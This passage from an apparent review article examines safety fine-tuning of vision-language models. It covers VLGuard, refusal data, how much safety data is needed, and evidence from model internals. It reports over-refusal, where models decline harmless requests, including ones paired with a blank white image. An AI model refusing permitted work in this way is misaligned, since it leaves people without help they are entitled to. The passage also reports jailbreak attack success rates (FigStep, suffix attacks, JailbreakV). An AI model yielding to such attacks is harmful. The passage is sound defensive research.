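| Yi-VL-6B, original | 93.5 | 99.6 | 58.5 | 4.8 |
| Yi-VL-6B, VLGuard | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 15.6 |
| Yi-VL-6B, medical refusals | 3.6 | 3.2 | 33.0 | 10.8 |

On the two image-based tests, training on refusals of harmless questions worked nearly as well as training on VLGuard. The effect depended on refusals making up a large enough share of the data, and it was much weaker when the team added them to full visual instruction tuning.

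Wang and colleagues argue that the models could not have learned this behavior from the medical data alone. Refusals made up 28.6% of the training examples, but LLaVA-1.5-7B refused nearly all the attacks, and its scores on two question-answering tests, ScienceQA and VizWiz, changed by no more than about 2 points. A model that could not recognize harmful requests would have refused about that share of all prompts, so roughly 70% of attacks would have succeeded and scores on visual question answering would have fallen by 15 to 20%. The training data contained no harmful requests, so any ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones must have come from earlier training.

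The replies offer some further support. When the tuned 7B model was shown a picture captioned "chemical weapons" and asked how to make the product, it gave the stock refusal and then added that developing such weapons is illegal and immoral. The safety data contained no such explanation.

### How selective the refusals are

The argument depends on the model refusing prompts because they are harmful, and several of the paper's own results cast doubt on this.

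Both attack benchmarks include health questions, and the model had just learned to refuse questions about medical images. The paper's sample replies include refusals to explain a persistent headache and fever and to list possible signs of arthritis, and each counts as a successful defense. Wang and colleagues also note that Llama Guard 3 generally didn't flag the original model's replies on health, finance and government decisions as harmful. Refusing these prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model recognizes harm. The stated reasons for refusing can also be rationalizations. In the arthritis example, the 7B model wrote that it was not programmed to give inaccurate information.

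The models also refused more harmless requests of an unfamiliar kind. They still answered at least 99.8% of a sample from LLaVA's training data. But on a sample from MMInstruct, another set of harmless instructions about images, the share they answered fell from 100% to 88.4% for the 7B model and 85.9% for the 13B model. With VLGuard, the share stayed at 99% or above. Wang and colleagues think the medical data contained many requests to describe images, which taught the models to refuse similar requests.

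In an appendix, the team drew the refused questions from LLaVA's training data instead of the medical set. The defense was weaker, and accuracy on ScienceQA fell by around 15%, close to the drop they had predicted for a model that refuses indiscriminately. Part of the apparent selectivity therefore comes from the medical questions looking different from the ordinary data. Most attack prompts also look unusual, so a model could do fairly well on these tests by answering prompts that resemble its ordinary data and refusing the rest. Yi-VL-6B also lost 18 points on VizWiz after training on medical refusals, compared with 7 after VLGuard, although the ordinary examples used with it did not come from that model's own training data.

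Unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. After the medical training, LLaVA-1.5-13B refused more of XSTest's unsafe prompts but no more of its safe ones, which suggests that the model has some sensitivity to harm.

The weaker results on text count against the simplest form of the compliance-bias account. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 18% of unsafe XSTest prompts after medical training, while Vicuna-7B answered 9.5% in the tests by Zong and colleagues. If the model had kept all of Vicuna's safety knowledge, restoring the option to refuse should have closed that gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that text-only safety needs knowledge the medical data doesn't contain, which would imply that the model forgot some of what Vicuna knew. Alternatively, the model may have a separate compliance bias for text, which refusals of questions about images barely affect.

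Medical refusals are more useful to developers as an experiment than as a training method. Later work still trains on harmful requests. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues for its first training stage but uses about 500 examples, roughly 60% of which are harmful requests with reasoned refusals.

### Whether safety carries over between text and images

Zong and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on an existing text-only safety dataset plus 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. This training protected against harmful text requests as well as VLGuard did. Plain AdvBench requests no longer succeeded, and the suffix attack's success rate fell from 78.3% to 8.9%. But FigStep still succeeded 87.0% of the time, and the model answered 56.6% of VLGuard's instructions about harmful images.

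The model also answered 85.1% of the harmful instructions about safe images, down from 87.5%. The harmful part of those prompts is in the text, so the model could have applied what it had just learned. VLGuard's instructions are less blunt than AdvBench's, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that the mere presence of an image makes the model more likely to comply. A general loss of safety knowledge is a less likely explanation, because training on the text data should have repaired it for both kinds of prompt.

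Unlearning, which lowers the probability of known harmful answers, does carry over from text to images. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) combined it with training on refusals and a penalty for changing the model's replies to normal prompts. Using only text, they reduced the success rates of two sets of image-based attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 75.7% to 7.5% and from 37.5% to 1.8%, as judged by Llama Guard. Unlearning makes harmful content less likely whatever the form of the request, which may be why it transfers when refusals alone do not. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) also reports that unlearning transfers better from text to images than the reverse, but that the resulting safety is often shallow.

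Chakraborty and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on image data, and the results depended heavily on the choice of safety examples. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse FigStep prompts barely helped against other attacks, which succeeded 61.1% and 38.2% of the time on the same two sets. Training on JailbreakV, a more varied collection of attacks, reduced those rates to 7.9% and 6.8%. If training on any kind of refusal were enough to remove a compliance bias, the FigStep refusals should have worked better. JailbreakV has an advantage on one test set because it resembles that set, but training on it also worked far better on the other. In practice, safety data should include varied requests and cover both text and images.

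Zong and colleagues tested whether the safety examples must cover every type of harm. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 VLGuard images, with everything privacy-related removed, plus 5,000 ordinary examples. Attack success on harmful images in the privacy category still fell to zero. The model evidently did not have to relearn refusal separately for each kind of harm.

However, this is a fairly easy test of generalization. The VLGuard test set has only 69 harmful images showing personal data, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%. The test instructions also match the training instructions in style, so the model may have recognized the style instead. The model may have kept its safety knowledge, or it may have learned to refuse anything that looks like VLGuard's harmful examples.

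### Evidence from inside the models

To find the cause, Lee and colleagues gave harmful text questions to Llama-2-Chat-7B and to the vision-language model they had built from it, then compared the two models' hidden states, the vectors each layer passes to the next. They measured cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It was close to 1 in the earliest layers, fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and fell to about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Shen Li and others had earlier identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognizing and refusing malicious requests.

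A change in hidden states doesn't show that those layers caused the loss of safety, especially since deeper layers changed more. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the visual training with different groups of layers frozen. The first two columns of numbers are attack success rates, and the last is average accuracy on three tests of image understanding.

| Frozen layers | Text-only attacks | Image-based attacks | Image understanding |
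|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 65.1 |
| 6–14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 65.2 |
| 15–31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 48.3 |

Only freezing the middle layers helped, and it did not reduce image understanding. It lowered the text-only rate by 17 points from 58.6%, or by 13 points if the unfrozen model's rate is 54.4%, as in the paper's main results. With Vicuna-7B as the starting model, the drop was 11 points. Changes in these layers therefore probably contribute to the loss. But Llama-2-Chat started at 10.4%, so about two thirds of the loss remained with those layers frozen.

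The freezing test is consistent with both accounts. Visual training could erase safety knowledge from the middle layers or add a tendency to comply there, and freezing them would prevent either. Protecting the chat model's middle layers helped mostly with text, while medical refusals helped mostly with images. The loss of refusals on text and the failure to refuse harmful images may therefore have partly different causes. Forgetting may better explain the first, and compliance bias the second.

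Lee and colleagues also trained the finished vision-language model further, either on more chat data about images or on VLGuard. The chat data hardly changed the model's hidden states on harmful text questions, while VLGuard reduced their similarity to the originals to nearly 0.7 in the higher layers. The team concluded that safety tuning and visual training pull the model in different directions. The evidence for this is weak, because a model that is about to refuse should have different hidden states from one that is about to answer. The measurement may only reflect that change in behavior, and it does not show what the model learned from VLGuard.

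More recent experiments give better evidence that safety knowledge survives. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activity on text prompts it accepted from its average on prompts it refused. When an image moved the model's activity along this direction, they pushed it further, without any training. They asked five recent models to caption safe and unsafe images. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose from 14.2% to 78.5% on unsafe images, but only from 0.1% to 2.2% on safe ones. InternVL3.5-8B's rose from 11.2% to 70.4% on unsafe images and from 0.5% to 10.3% on safe ones. These models must already have had information that separated most harmful images from safe ones, but they were not using it to refuse.

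The method worked only after the researchers corrected for the general effect of adding an image, which they estimated from randomly colored pictures. Without that correction, one model refused 99.2% of safe images. This points to a third account, in which images shift the model's internal activity away from the patterns its text-based safety training covers. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes such a shift and recovers much of the lost safety by adjusting the model's activity as it runs. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) locates the mismatch in the layers where the safety mechanism operates.

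Researchers disagree on the details of the shift. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports that images make requests look safer to the model, whereas D'Incà and colleagues found that images of both kinds pushed activity toward refusal. They studied different models and measured the shift differently, so both could be right. Either way, the third account would explain why text-only refusals carry over so poorly and why safety examples with images work so quickly. The model would only have to apply what it has already learned about harmful requests when a prompt includes an image.

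It is less clear how general that knowledge is. Li and colleagues searched their ten recent models for individual neurons that support refusal. They found 48 to 130 per model for text but at most 9 for images, and two models had no such neurons for images. Disabling the image neurons typically reduced refusals by 17 percentage points on harmful images like those used in the search. However, these neurons seemed to respond to recurring visual patterns in those images rather than to harmfulness in general. The relevant information could be spread across many neurons, which such a search would miss. But the models may also recognize some harmful images only because they look familiar.

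## How many safety examples are needed

VLGuard's 2,000 refusals worked under both procedures. Zong and colleagues stopped at 2,000 images because GPT-4V was expensive to use, not because they had compared dataset sizes, and they left larger sets to later work. Tests with fewer examples suggest that in post-hoc fine-tuning, a small part of the 2,000 is enough to improve safety on plain harmful requests, but defending against jailbreaks takes a larger part. Nobody seems to have looked for the minimum for mixed fine-tuning.

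### Three measures of dose

The amount of safety data can mean the number of different safety examples, the safety share, or the number of times the model trains on a safety example. These measures can differ greatly between two runs that use the same dataset. The table gives them for LLaVA-1.5-7B at a batch size of 128.

| | Mixed | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Different safety examples | 2,000 | 2,000 |
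| All training examples | about 667,000 | 7,000 |
| Safety share | 0.3% | 28.6% |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 3 |
| Times the model sees a safety example | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Weight updates | about 5,200 | about 164 |
| Safety examples per batch, on average | 0.4 | 37 |

Each VLGuard image counts as one example in these figures, because the dataset stores both instructions about a safe image as a single conversation. Counting instruction-response pairs instead lowers the post-hoc share to about 25%, since the harmless instructions then count as separate ordinary examples. It raises the mixed share to about 0.45% if all 3,000 pairs count as safety data. Comparing shares across papers therefore requires checking what each paper counted.

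Both runs use the same number of safety examples, but their share of the training data is about 95 times higher in the post-hoc run. In the mixed run, about two thirds of the batches contain no safety examples. A mixed run would need 266,000 safety examples to reach the post-hoc share of 28.6%. Including VLGuard three times in the mixed run would match the post-hoc run's 6,000 exposures, but the share would be only 0.9%.

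Both runs still brought most attack success rates close to zero, so the share of safety examples alone can't determine the result. The starting model and the content of the safety examples also matter.

Most experiments on the amount of safety data change several things at once. Adding safety examples to a fixed set of ordinary data increases their number, their share of the data, and the length of training. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a text-only study that varied its safety data from 100 examples to 63,094, acknowledges that larger datasets generally also meant more weight updates because its training schedule stayed fixed. Such experiments can still help a developer decide how much data to collect, but they don't show which change caused the improvement.

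### Varying the dose in post-hoc runs

Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with six amounts of safety data, from 100 to 2,000 examples, and kept the amount of ordinary data constant. The next table gives other measures of how much safety data each run used. We assume the team's usual 5,000 ordinary examples, three passes over the data and a batch size of 128.

| Safety examples | Safety share | Safety examples per batch | Total exposures | Weight updates |
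|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 2.5 | 300 | 120 |
| 200 | 3.8% | 4.9 | 600 | 122 |
| 500 | 9.1% | 11.6 | 1,500 | 129 |
| 1,000 | 16.7% | 21.3 | 3,000 | 141 |
| 1,500 | 23.1% | 29.5 | 4,500 | 152 |
| 2,000 | 28.6% | 36.6 | 6,000 | 164 |

A small number of examples was enough to improve safety on plain harmful requests, both in AdvBench and in the unsafe half of XSTest. Resistance to the suffix attack improved with more examples. The difference may be partly because the original model already refused most plain requests, which left less room for improvement. After LoRA training on all of VLGuard, 0.2% of plain AdvBench requests and 12.3% of suffix attacks still succeeded.

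Zong and colleagues also report that the model could still answer safe XSTest prompts as the safety data grew, although the LoRA version trained with all of VLGuard refused 22.8% of these prompts, compared with 8.8% for the original model.

The tests they discuss all use only text, so the results don't show how many examples are needed to stop attacks through images. The team's run on 500 VLGuard images without privacy examples is only weak evidence on this question because its test was easy.

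Wang and colleagues measured image-based attacks directly. They used their refusals of harmless medical questions as the safety data and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B five times, mixing increasing numbers of refusals with 5,000 ordinary examples, up to 28.6% of the data. It took a smaller share of refusals to reduce the success of MM-SafetyBench attacks than of FigStep attacks, which still often succeeded when the share was small. Both attacks had worked almost every time against the original model, so different starting rates don't explain the gap. Scores on the two visual question-answering tests, VizWiz and ScienceQA, changed little at any share.

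Wang and colleagues conclude that a 28.6% share is enough to counteract the compliance bias. This figure is an upper bound, because they chose it to match VLGuard's size and tested nothing higher. It also applies to refusal examples that contain no harmful requests. A developer using real safety examples can probably use a smaller share, because those examples also show the model what to refuse.

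In both experiments, the number of safety examples that looks sufficient depends on the attack. A developer who tests only with plain requests would use too few. Post-hoc runs are short enough that a developer could train models on several different numbers of examples in a day, and test each model on suffix attacks and harmful images as well as plain requests.

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar trade-off with another LoRA-based method. Raising the proportion of safety data lowered attack success but slightly reduced helpfulness.

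### Holding the share constant

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoT*, varied the number of safety examples while keeping them at 50% of the training data. They trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to give a short reason before refusing, using stock sentences that name the type of harm. Their full safety set had 2,030 unsafe image-question pairs, mostly from MM-SafetyBench, and they added an equal number of ordinary examples. They reduced the unsafe set in steps to 100 and cut the ordinary data to match.

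They tested the models on MSSBench, which has 300 neutral questions. Each question appears once with an image that makes it safe to answer and once with an image that makes it unsafe, so a model can't tell from the text alone whether to answer. They scored the replies by phrase matching and with a language model as judge. The table gives the results in percent, and higher is better in every column.

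| Unsafe training examples | Harmful refused, phrase matching | Harmless answered, phrase matching | Harmful refused, model judge | Harmless answered, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3 | 99.7 | 12.3 | 98.7 |
| 100 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 46.2 | 91.2 |
| 200 | 35.4 | 81.6 | 44.9 | 84.8 |
| 500 | 40.0 | 78.4 | 57.1 | 68.9 |
| 1,000 | 42.9 | 75.9 | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| 2,030 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 51.7 | 67.0 |

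Ma and colleagues conclude that smaller datasets often perform better, based on overall accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on the two kinds of request. As they cut the data from 2,030 examples to 100, overall accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.4% when scored by phrase matching and from 59.4% to 68.7% when scored by the model judge.

That conclusion depends on treating a needless refusal and a harmful answer as equally bad. By phrase matching, the model trained on 100 examples failed to refuse 69% of the harmful requests, compared with 39% for the model trained on 2,030. A developer worried mainly about harm would prefer the second model. The model judge's results support that choice less, because they show refusals of harmful requests peaking at 1,000 examples and then falling.

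The experiment is more informative about over-refusal. The share of harmless requests refused, measured by phrase matching, rose from 10.5% with 100 examples to 44.0% with 2,030. The ratio of safety to ordinary data stayed fixed, so the increase must come from the number of examples or from the longer training that came with it. Keeping that ratio fixed is therefore not enough to control over-refusal when a safety dataset grows.

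How many safety examples a model can be trained on before it refuses too many harmless requests depends partly on how the refusals are written. When Ma and colleagues trained the same model on all 2,030 examples with plain refusals instead of reasons, it answered only 0.25% of MSSBench's harmless requests, as scored by the model judge. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 20.6% after the same training. Wang and colleagues had found a much smaller effect when they replaced VLGuard's explanations with a fixed refusal, but they used a smaller share of safety examples and tested with XSTest, where the harmless prompts are text-only. Either difference could explain why the effect was smaller.

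### The 0.3% and 0.1% figures

The claim that safety examples can work at 0.3% of the training data for LLaVA-1.5, or 0.1% for MiniGPT-v2, comes from Zong and colleagues' mixed runs. In those runs, the team tried only one amount of safety data with each model's training set. They did not test fewer examples to find where protection fails, or more to see whether it improves.

The 0.3% share is just the result of adding 2,000 safety examples to LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 training examples. In a training set ten times larger, the same 2,000 would make up 0.03%, and these experiments don't show whether they would still work. A developer with a set that large would have to choose between using 2,000 safety examples and using 20,000 to keep the share at 0.3%.

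The post-hoc experiments worked with a few hundred safety examples, but they don't establish the minimum for mixed training either. Their smallest run used only 100 safety examples, but these made up 2% of the data, more than six times the share in the mixed run. The post-hoc runs also started from a finished vision-language model rather than a chat model.

MiniGPT-v2's 0.1% safety share is harder to interpret because Zong and colleagues don't give the total number of examples used to calculate it. The third training stage also weights its datasets unequally, so the share of safety examples in the files may differ from the share used in training. MiniGPT-v2 was less protected than LLaVA, but the low share is probably not the main reason. The post-hoc version of MiniGPT-v2 had a far higher safety share and did no better on harmful images.

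In a mixed run, the content of the safety examples seems to matter more than their exact share. VLGuard reduced FigStep's success rate to zero at a share of 0.3%, whereas Wang and colleagues' harmless medical refusals hardly affected it even when they equalled 5% of the ordinary data. Wang and colleagues appear to have published the only comparison of different shares within full visual instruction tuning, and it covers just two shares of one unusual kind of safety data. Computing time is a likely reason for the lack of others, since each of their full runs took about 18 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about two hours for a post-hoc run with LoRA.

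### Larger vision-language datasets

Some teams have used far more than 2,000 examples, usually with preference training, in which the model is given a better and a worse reply to the same request and learns to favor the better one. *SPA-VL* (2024) reports tests with about 100, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 90,000 such examples. Attack success fell steadily as the number of examples grew, on MM-SafetyBench and on AdvBench with and without the suffix. Preference training may need more data because it teaches the model to rank replies, whereas VLGuard gives it a refusal to copy. These results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary safety fine-tuning would benefit from 90,000 examples.

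A large dataset can also leave gaps. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a set of 53,101 examples, 54% of them unsafe requests, and first used it for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the scores of three newer models, in percent, before and after this fine-tuning. Higher scores are safer, and the average covers eight safety tests, including JailbreakV.

| Model | Average, before → after | JailbreakV, before → after |
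|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5 → 87.1 | 72.5 → 54.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.8 → 89.0 | 72.5 → 62.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.0 → 90.5 | 60.0 → 63.2 |

Fine-tuning on this much data raised the average scores of the two less safe models but made both more vulnerable to JailbreakV's attacks. Qwen3-VL-8B was already the safest of the three, and its average score fell slightly. When Wu and colleagues followed this with preference training on the same dataset, all three models averaged more than 96%, and their JailbreakV scores rose to between 79.6% and 86.1%. The second stage added no new requests, so the improvement came from the change in training method. For a recent model that already refuses most harmful requests, collecting more refusals of the same kind may not be worth the effort.

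### Text-only evidence

Experiments on text-only language models have tested more different amounts of safety data, though their results may not carry over to vision-language models. The idea that a small amount is enough comes largely from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2023), which is also the source of Zong and colleagues' text-only comparison data. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Bianchi and colleagues showed that when refusals make up about 5% of the training data, a model often responds safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

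Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe with 1,000 refusals and 20,000 ordinary examples, so refusals made up 4.8% of the data. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B refused more than 75%. But the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together during training, which suggests that stopping a run early would reduce over-refusal but also make the model less safe.

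Two studies found that most of the gain came within about 1,000 examples. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tests training on 600 to 1,800 safety examples without ordinary data. The rate of unsafe replies fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000, but only to 0.70% with 1,800. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%, with no clear trend. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples for models that reason step by step before answering, and concludes that 1,000 is enough. Training on 1,000 examples gave much lower attack success than training on 100, with slightly more over-refusal and no loss of reasoning ability.

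Harder attacks again seem to need more safety examples than plain requests do. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models that had never been through chat training on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, but with an average of 21% across four harder tests, including WildJailbreak.

Kim and Kim also reduced over-refusal without changing the number of safety examples. They removed the standard refusal sentence from each example and left only the explanation of why the request was harmful. The share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered rose from 39% to 71%. Compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests stayed at 2%, but compliance with a second set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%. The pattern held with larger safety datasets. Together with Ma and colleagues' results, this suggests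 that a developer whose model refuses too much should look at the wording of the refusals before removing safety examples.

Adding more examples of one kind of harmful request eventually stops making a model safer on other kinds. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describes a preference-training experiment with two types of safety data, explicitly harmful and implicitly harmful. The researchers fixed the number of implicit examples at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 and increased the explicit ones from zero to 100,000. The model at first became safer on both types, but later improved only on explicit requests. The researchers concluded that about 13,000 well-chosen examples, 3,000 of them implicit, could achieve excellent safety.

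### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Adding poor safety data can even do harm. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and mixed in one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 per run. They drew the safety examples from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, either at random or with their own selection method. The table gives average attack success rates in percent, so lower is safer.

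| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 59.2 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1 | 50.1 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 62.4 | 37.8 | 30.0 |

Random examples from BeaverTails made every model less safe than using no safety data at all, while the same number from Aegis made every model safer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy examples in BeaverTails. In one, the user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe reply starts to suggest how. A few dozen bad examples can apparently make a model much less safe, so it is worth reading a sample of any safety dataset before training on it.

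The team then varied the ratio while fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With BeaverTails, attack success rose as they added more safety data. With Aegis, a small amount of safety data sharply reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the narrow range of risks in the selected examples. When safety improved, over-refusal generally rose too.

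Their selection method favors requests the model currently handles badly. For each candidate, it uses the model's internal activity to measure how much closer the dataset's reply is to a refusal than the model's own reply, and it keeps the examples with the largest gaps. A simpler experiment supports the idea. The team divided harmful Aegis requests into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired every request with the same refusal sentence. Training on the requests the model had answered unsafely led to lower attack success in all three models.

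A vision-language developer could apply the same principle by running the model on candidate safety examples and keeping those it fails to refuse, although Zhang and colleagues tested the principle only on text. This would probably keep most of VLGuard's refusal examples for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which originally answered most of the requests it should have refused in VLGuard's test set. A newer model might already refuse most such requests, leaving far fewer than 2,000 useful examples in the dataset.

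## How much ordinary data a post-hoc run needs

Post-hoc training leaves a model refusing a large share of harmless requests if it omits the 5,000 ordinary examples in Zong and colleagues' recipe. Other teams have used from one ordinary example per eight safety examples to about 25 per refusal. The kind of harmless request in the training data seems to matter at least as much as the number.

### Training on safety data alone

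Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on four models with LoRA, and the share fell in all of them. The table gives the percentage of XSTest prompts each model answered, which should be high for harmless prompts and low for harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless: original | Harmless: VLGuard alone | Harmless: with 5,000 ordinary | Harmful: VLGuard alone | Harmful: with 5,000 ordinary |
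|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (Zong and colleagues) | 91.2 | 41.6 | 80.8 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (Wang and colleagues) | 92.0 | 52.0 | 77.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 90.0 | 61.6 | 77.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral | 94.8 | 43.2 | 87.6 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Llama-3 | 90.4 | 60.4 | 82.8 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

Adding ordinary data recovered much of the loss but never all of it, and it made the models slightly less safe. With the added data, the Mistral model answered 111 more of the 250 harmless prompts and 20 more of the 200 harmful ones. Most developers would accept that trade-off, but it limits how much ordinary data they can add.

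VLGuard's roughly 1,000 answered instructions were too few, or too unlike XSTest's text-only prompts, to prevent the damage. The damage also happens within about 47 weight updates, the full length of training on VLGuard alone with the team's usual batch size and three passes over the data.

Standard capability tests can fail to show that a model refuses harmless requests. Zong and colleagues' model averaged 61.4% on vision-language tests before safety training and 61.6% after training on VLGuard alone. Typical test questions, such as what a photograph shows or which answer to a science question is correct, rarely resemble dangerous requests, so a model can answer them well while refusing to explain how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues found that the 7B model lost 4 to 6 points on ScienceQA but gained slightly on VizWiz. A developer who checks only capability scores could release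 a model that refuses half of all harmless requests containing an alarming word.

Newer models show the same fault on requests with images. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, trained InternVL2.5-8B on VLGuard without the 5,000 ordinary examples. Its accuracy on MSSBench's harmless requests fell from 99.7% to 63.3%. Its refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless image requests that look risky, rose from 5.7% to 87.3% after VLGuard training.

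The team also tested whether the models were reacting to the content of the images by pairing MSSBench's harmless instructions with a plain white picture. InternVL2.5-8B refused 48.7% of these instructions with the white picture and 38.0% with no image. A VLGuard-trained Qwen2-VL-7B refused 42.2% and 17.6%, respectively. A white picture contains nothing harmful, so these models had partly learned to refuse because an image was present.

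Ding and colleagues present this as a weakness of VLGuard. But they left out most of the ordinary data that Zong and colleagues consider essential, so their results are better evidence about training on safety data alone than about the full recipe.

### Where the ordinary data come from

To test whether the ordinary data must come from the model's own training set, Zong and colleagues replaced LLaVA's data with 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a text-only instruction dataset. The model then answered 81.1% of harmless XSTest prompts, almost the same as the 80.8% with LLaVA data. It answered 8.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 6.0%, and averaged 61.5% on the vision-language tests, compared with 62.8%.

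The paper describes these runs as LoRA training, but its figures for LLaVA data match the full fine-tuning run. The LoRA run in the main results answered 77.2% of the harmless prompts. Compared with either run, Alpaca was an adequate substitute for LLaVA data on this test.

However, XSTest is text-only, so text-only ordinary data should do best on it. Zong and colleagues did not measure whether Alpaca also prevents needless refusals of harmless requests with images. Given the results with white pictures, a developer who combines image-based refusals with text-only ordinary data should test for such refusals.

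Using ordinary data from another model's training set can also lower a model's scores. Wang and colleagues used ordinary examples from LLaVA-1.5's training set for every model, because the data for LLaVA-NeXT and Yi-VL-6B were not public. After VLGuard training, the two LLaVA-1.5 models stayed within about 1.3 points of their original VizWiz scores. LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral fell from 65.0% to 53.2%, and Yi-VL-6B fell from 66.2% to 59.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mismatch in training data caused the larger losses.

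That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the models differ in other ways and nobody could repeat the runs with the original data. The pattern is also inconsistent across tests, since Yi-VL-6B's overall ScienceQA score rose by about 4 points after the same training.

SafeLLaVA, a 2026 family of safety-tuned LLaVA-1.5 models, was trained on a safety dataset called HoliSafe plus ordinary LLaVA examples. Its developers applied the same recipe to Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Average scores on four capability tests rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points for the two LLaVA models but fell by 0.1 to 1.2 points for the other four models. Gemma3-27B lost 4.9 points on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. These losses are in the same direction as those on VizWiz but much smaller. One possible reason for them is that LLaVA's data are older and simpler than what the newer models learned from,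 so training on them makes the newer models' answers worse.

Ordinary data should also cover the skills the developer wants to keep. Ding and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B on a version of VLGuard with reasoned answers. The model's score on MuirBench, a test with questions about several images at once, fell from 51.4% to 45.9%. Adding 500 examples from M4-Instruct, a dataset built for multi-image, video and 3D input, brought the score back to 51.5%. A much larger random sample from other sources raised it only to 47.6%, even though ordinary data then made up 75% of the training set. The larger sample did better on one single-image test, however.

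### How the amounts compare

Published recipes differ widely in their share of ordinary data. In the table, the harmless instructions that come with VLGuard count as ordinary data, and the whole HoliSafe training set counts as safety data.

| Recipe | Safety examples | Ordinary examples | Ordinary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRage (Ding and colleagues) | about 4,000 | 500 | 11% |
| VLGuard alone | 2,000 | about 1,000 | 33% |
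| SafeLLaVA-7B | 10,215 | 10,000 | 49% |
| SafeCoT (Ma and colleagues) | 2,030 | 2,030 | 50% |
| VLGuard with 5,000 ordinary examples (Zong and colleagues) | 2,000 | about 6,000 | 75% |
| Visual grounding, Qwen3-VL-8B (Shayegani and colleagues) | 120 | 2,948 | 96% |

MIRage's low share of ordinary data depends on how its safety answers are written. Each one describes two images, reasons about the danger of combining them and then gives a safe reply, so even the harmful requests train image understanding. InternVL2.5-8B averaged 60.5% on five capability tests before this training, 60.5% after a version with no ordinary data, and 61.3% after the version with the 500 ordinary examples.

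Plain refusals would need more ordinary data than this. When Ding and colleagues reworded the safety answers to begin with "I'm sorry", accuracy on MSSBench's harmless requests fell from 87.7% to 43.7%. A developer who copies the 11% figure should therefore also copy the style of the answers.

SafeLLaVA's developers varied the amount of ordinary data while keeping their safety set fixed. The next table shows average attack success and the share of harmless requests refused, both in percent and measured by phrase matching. Lower is better for both.

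| Ordinary examples added | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 14.1 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| 15,000 | 19.2 | 0.1 |

They chose 10,000 ordinary examples as the best compromise. On these figures, though, a developer could reasonably choose none, because leaving out the ordinary data added less than one refusal per hundred harmless requests and lowered attack success by 5 points.

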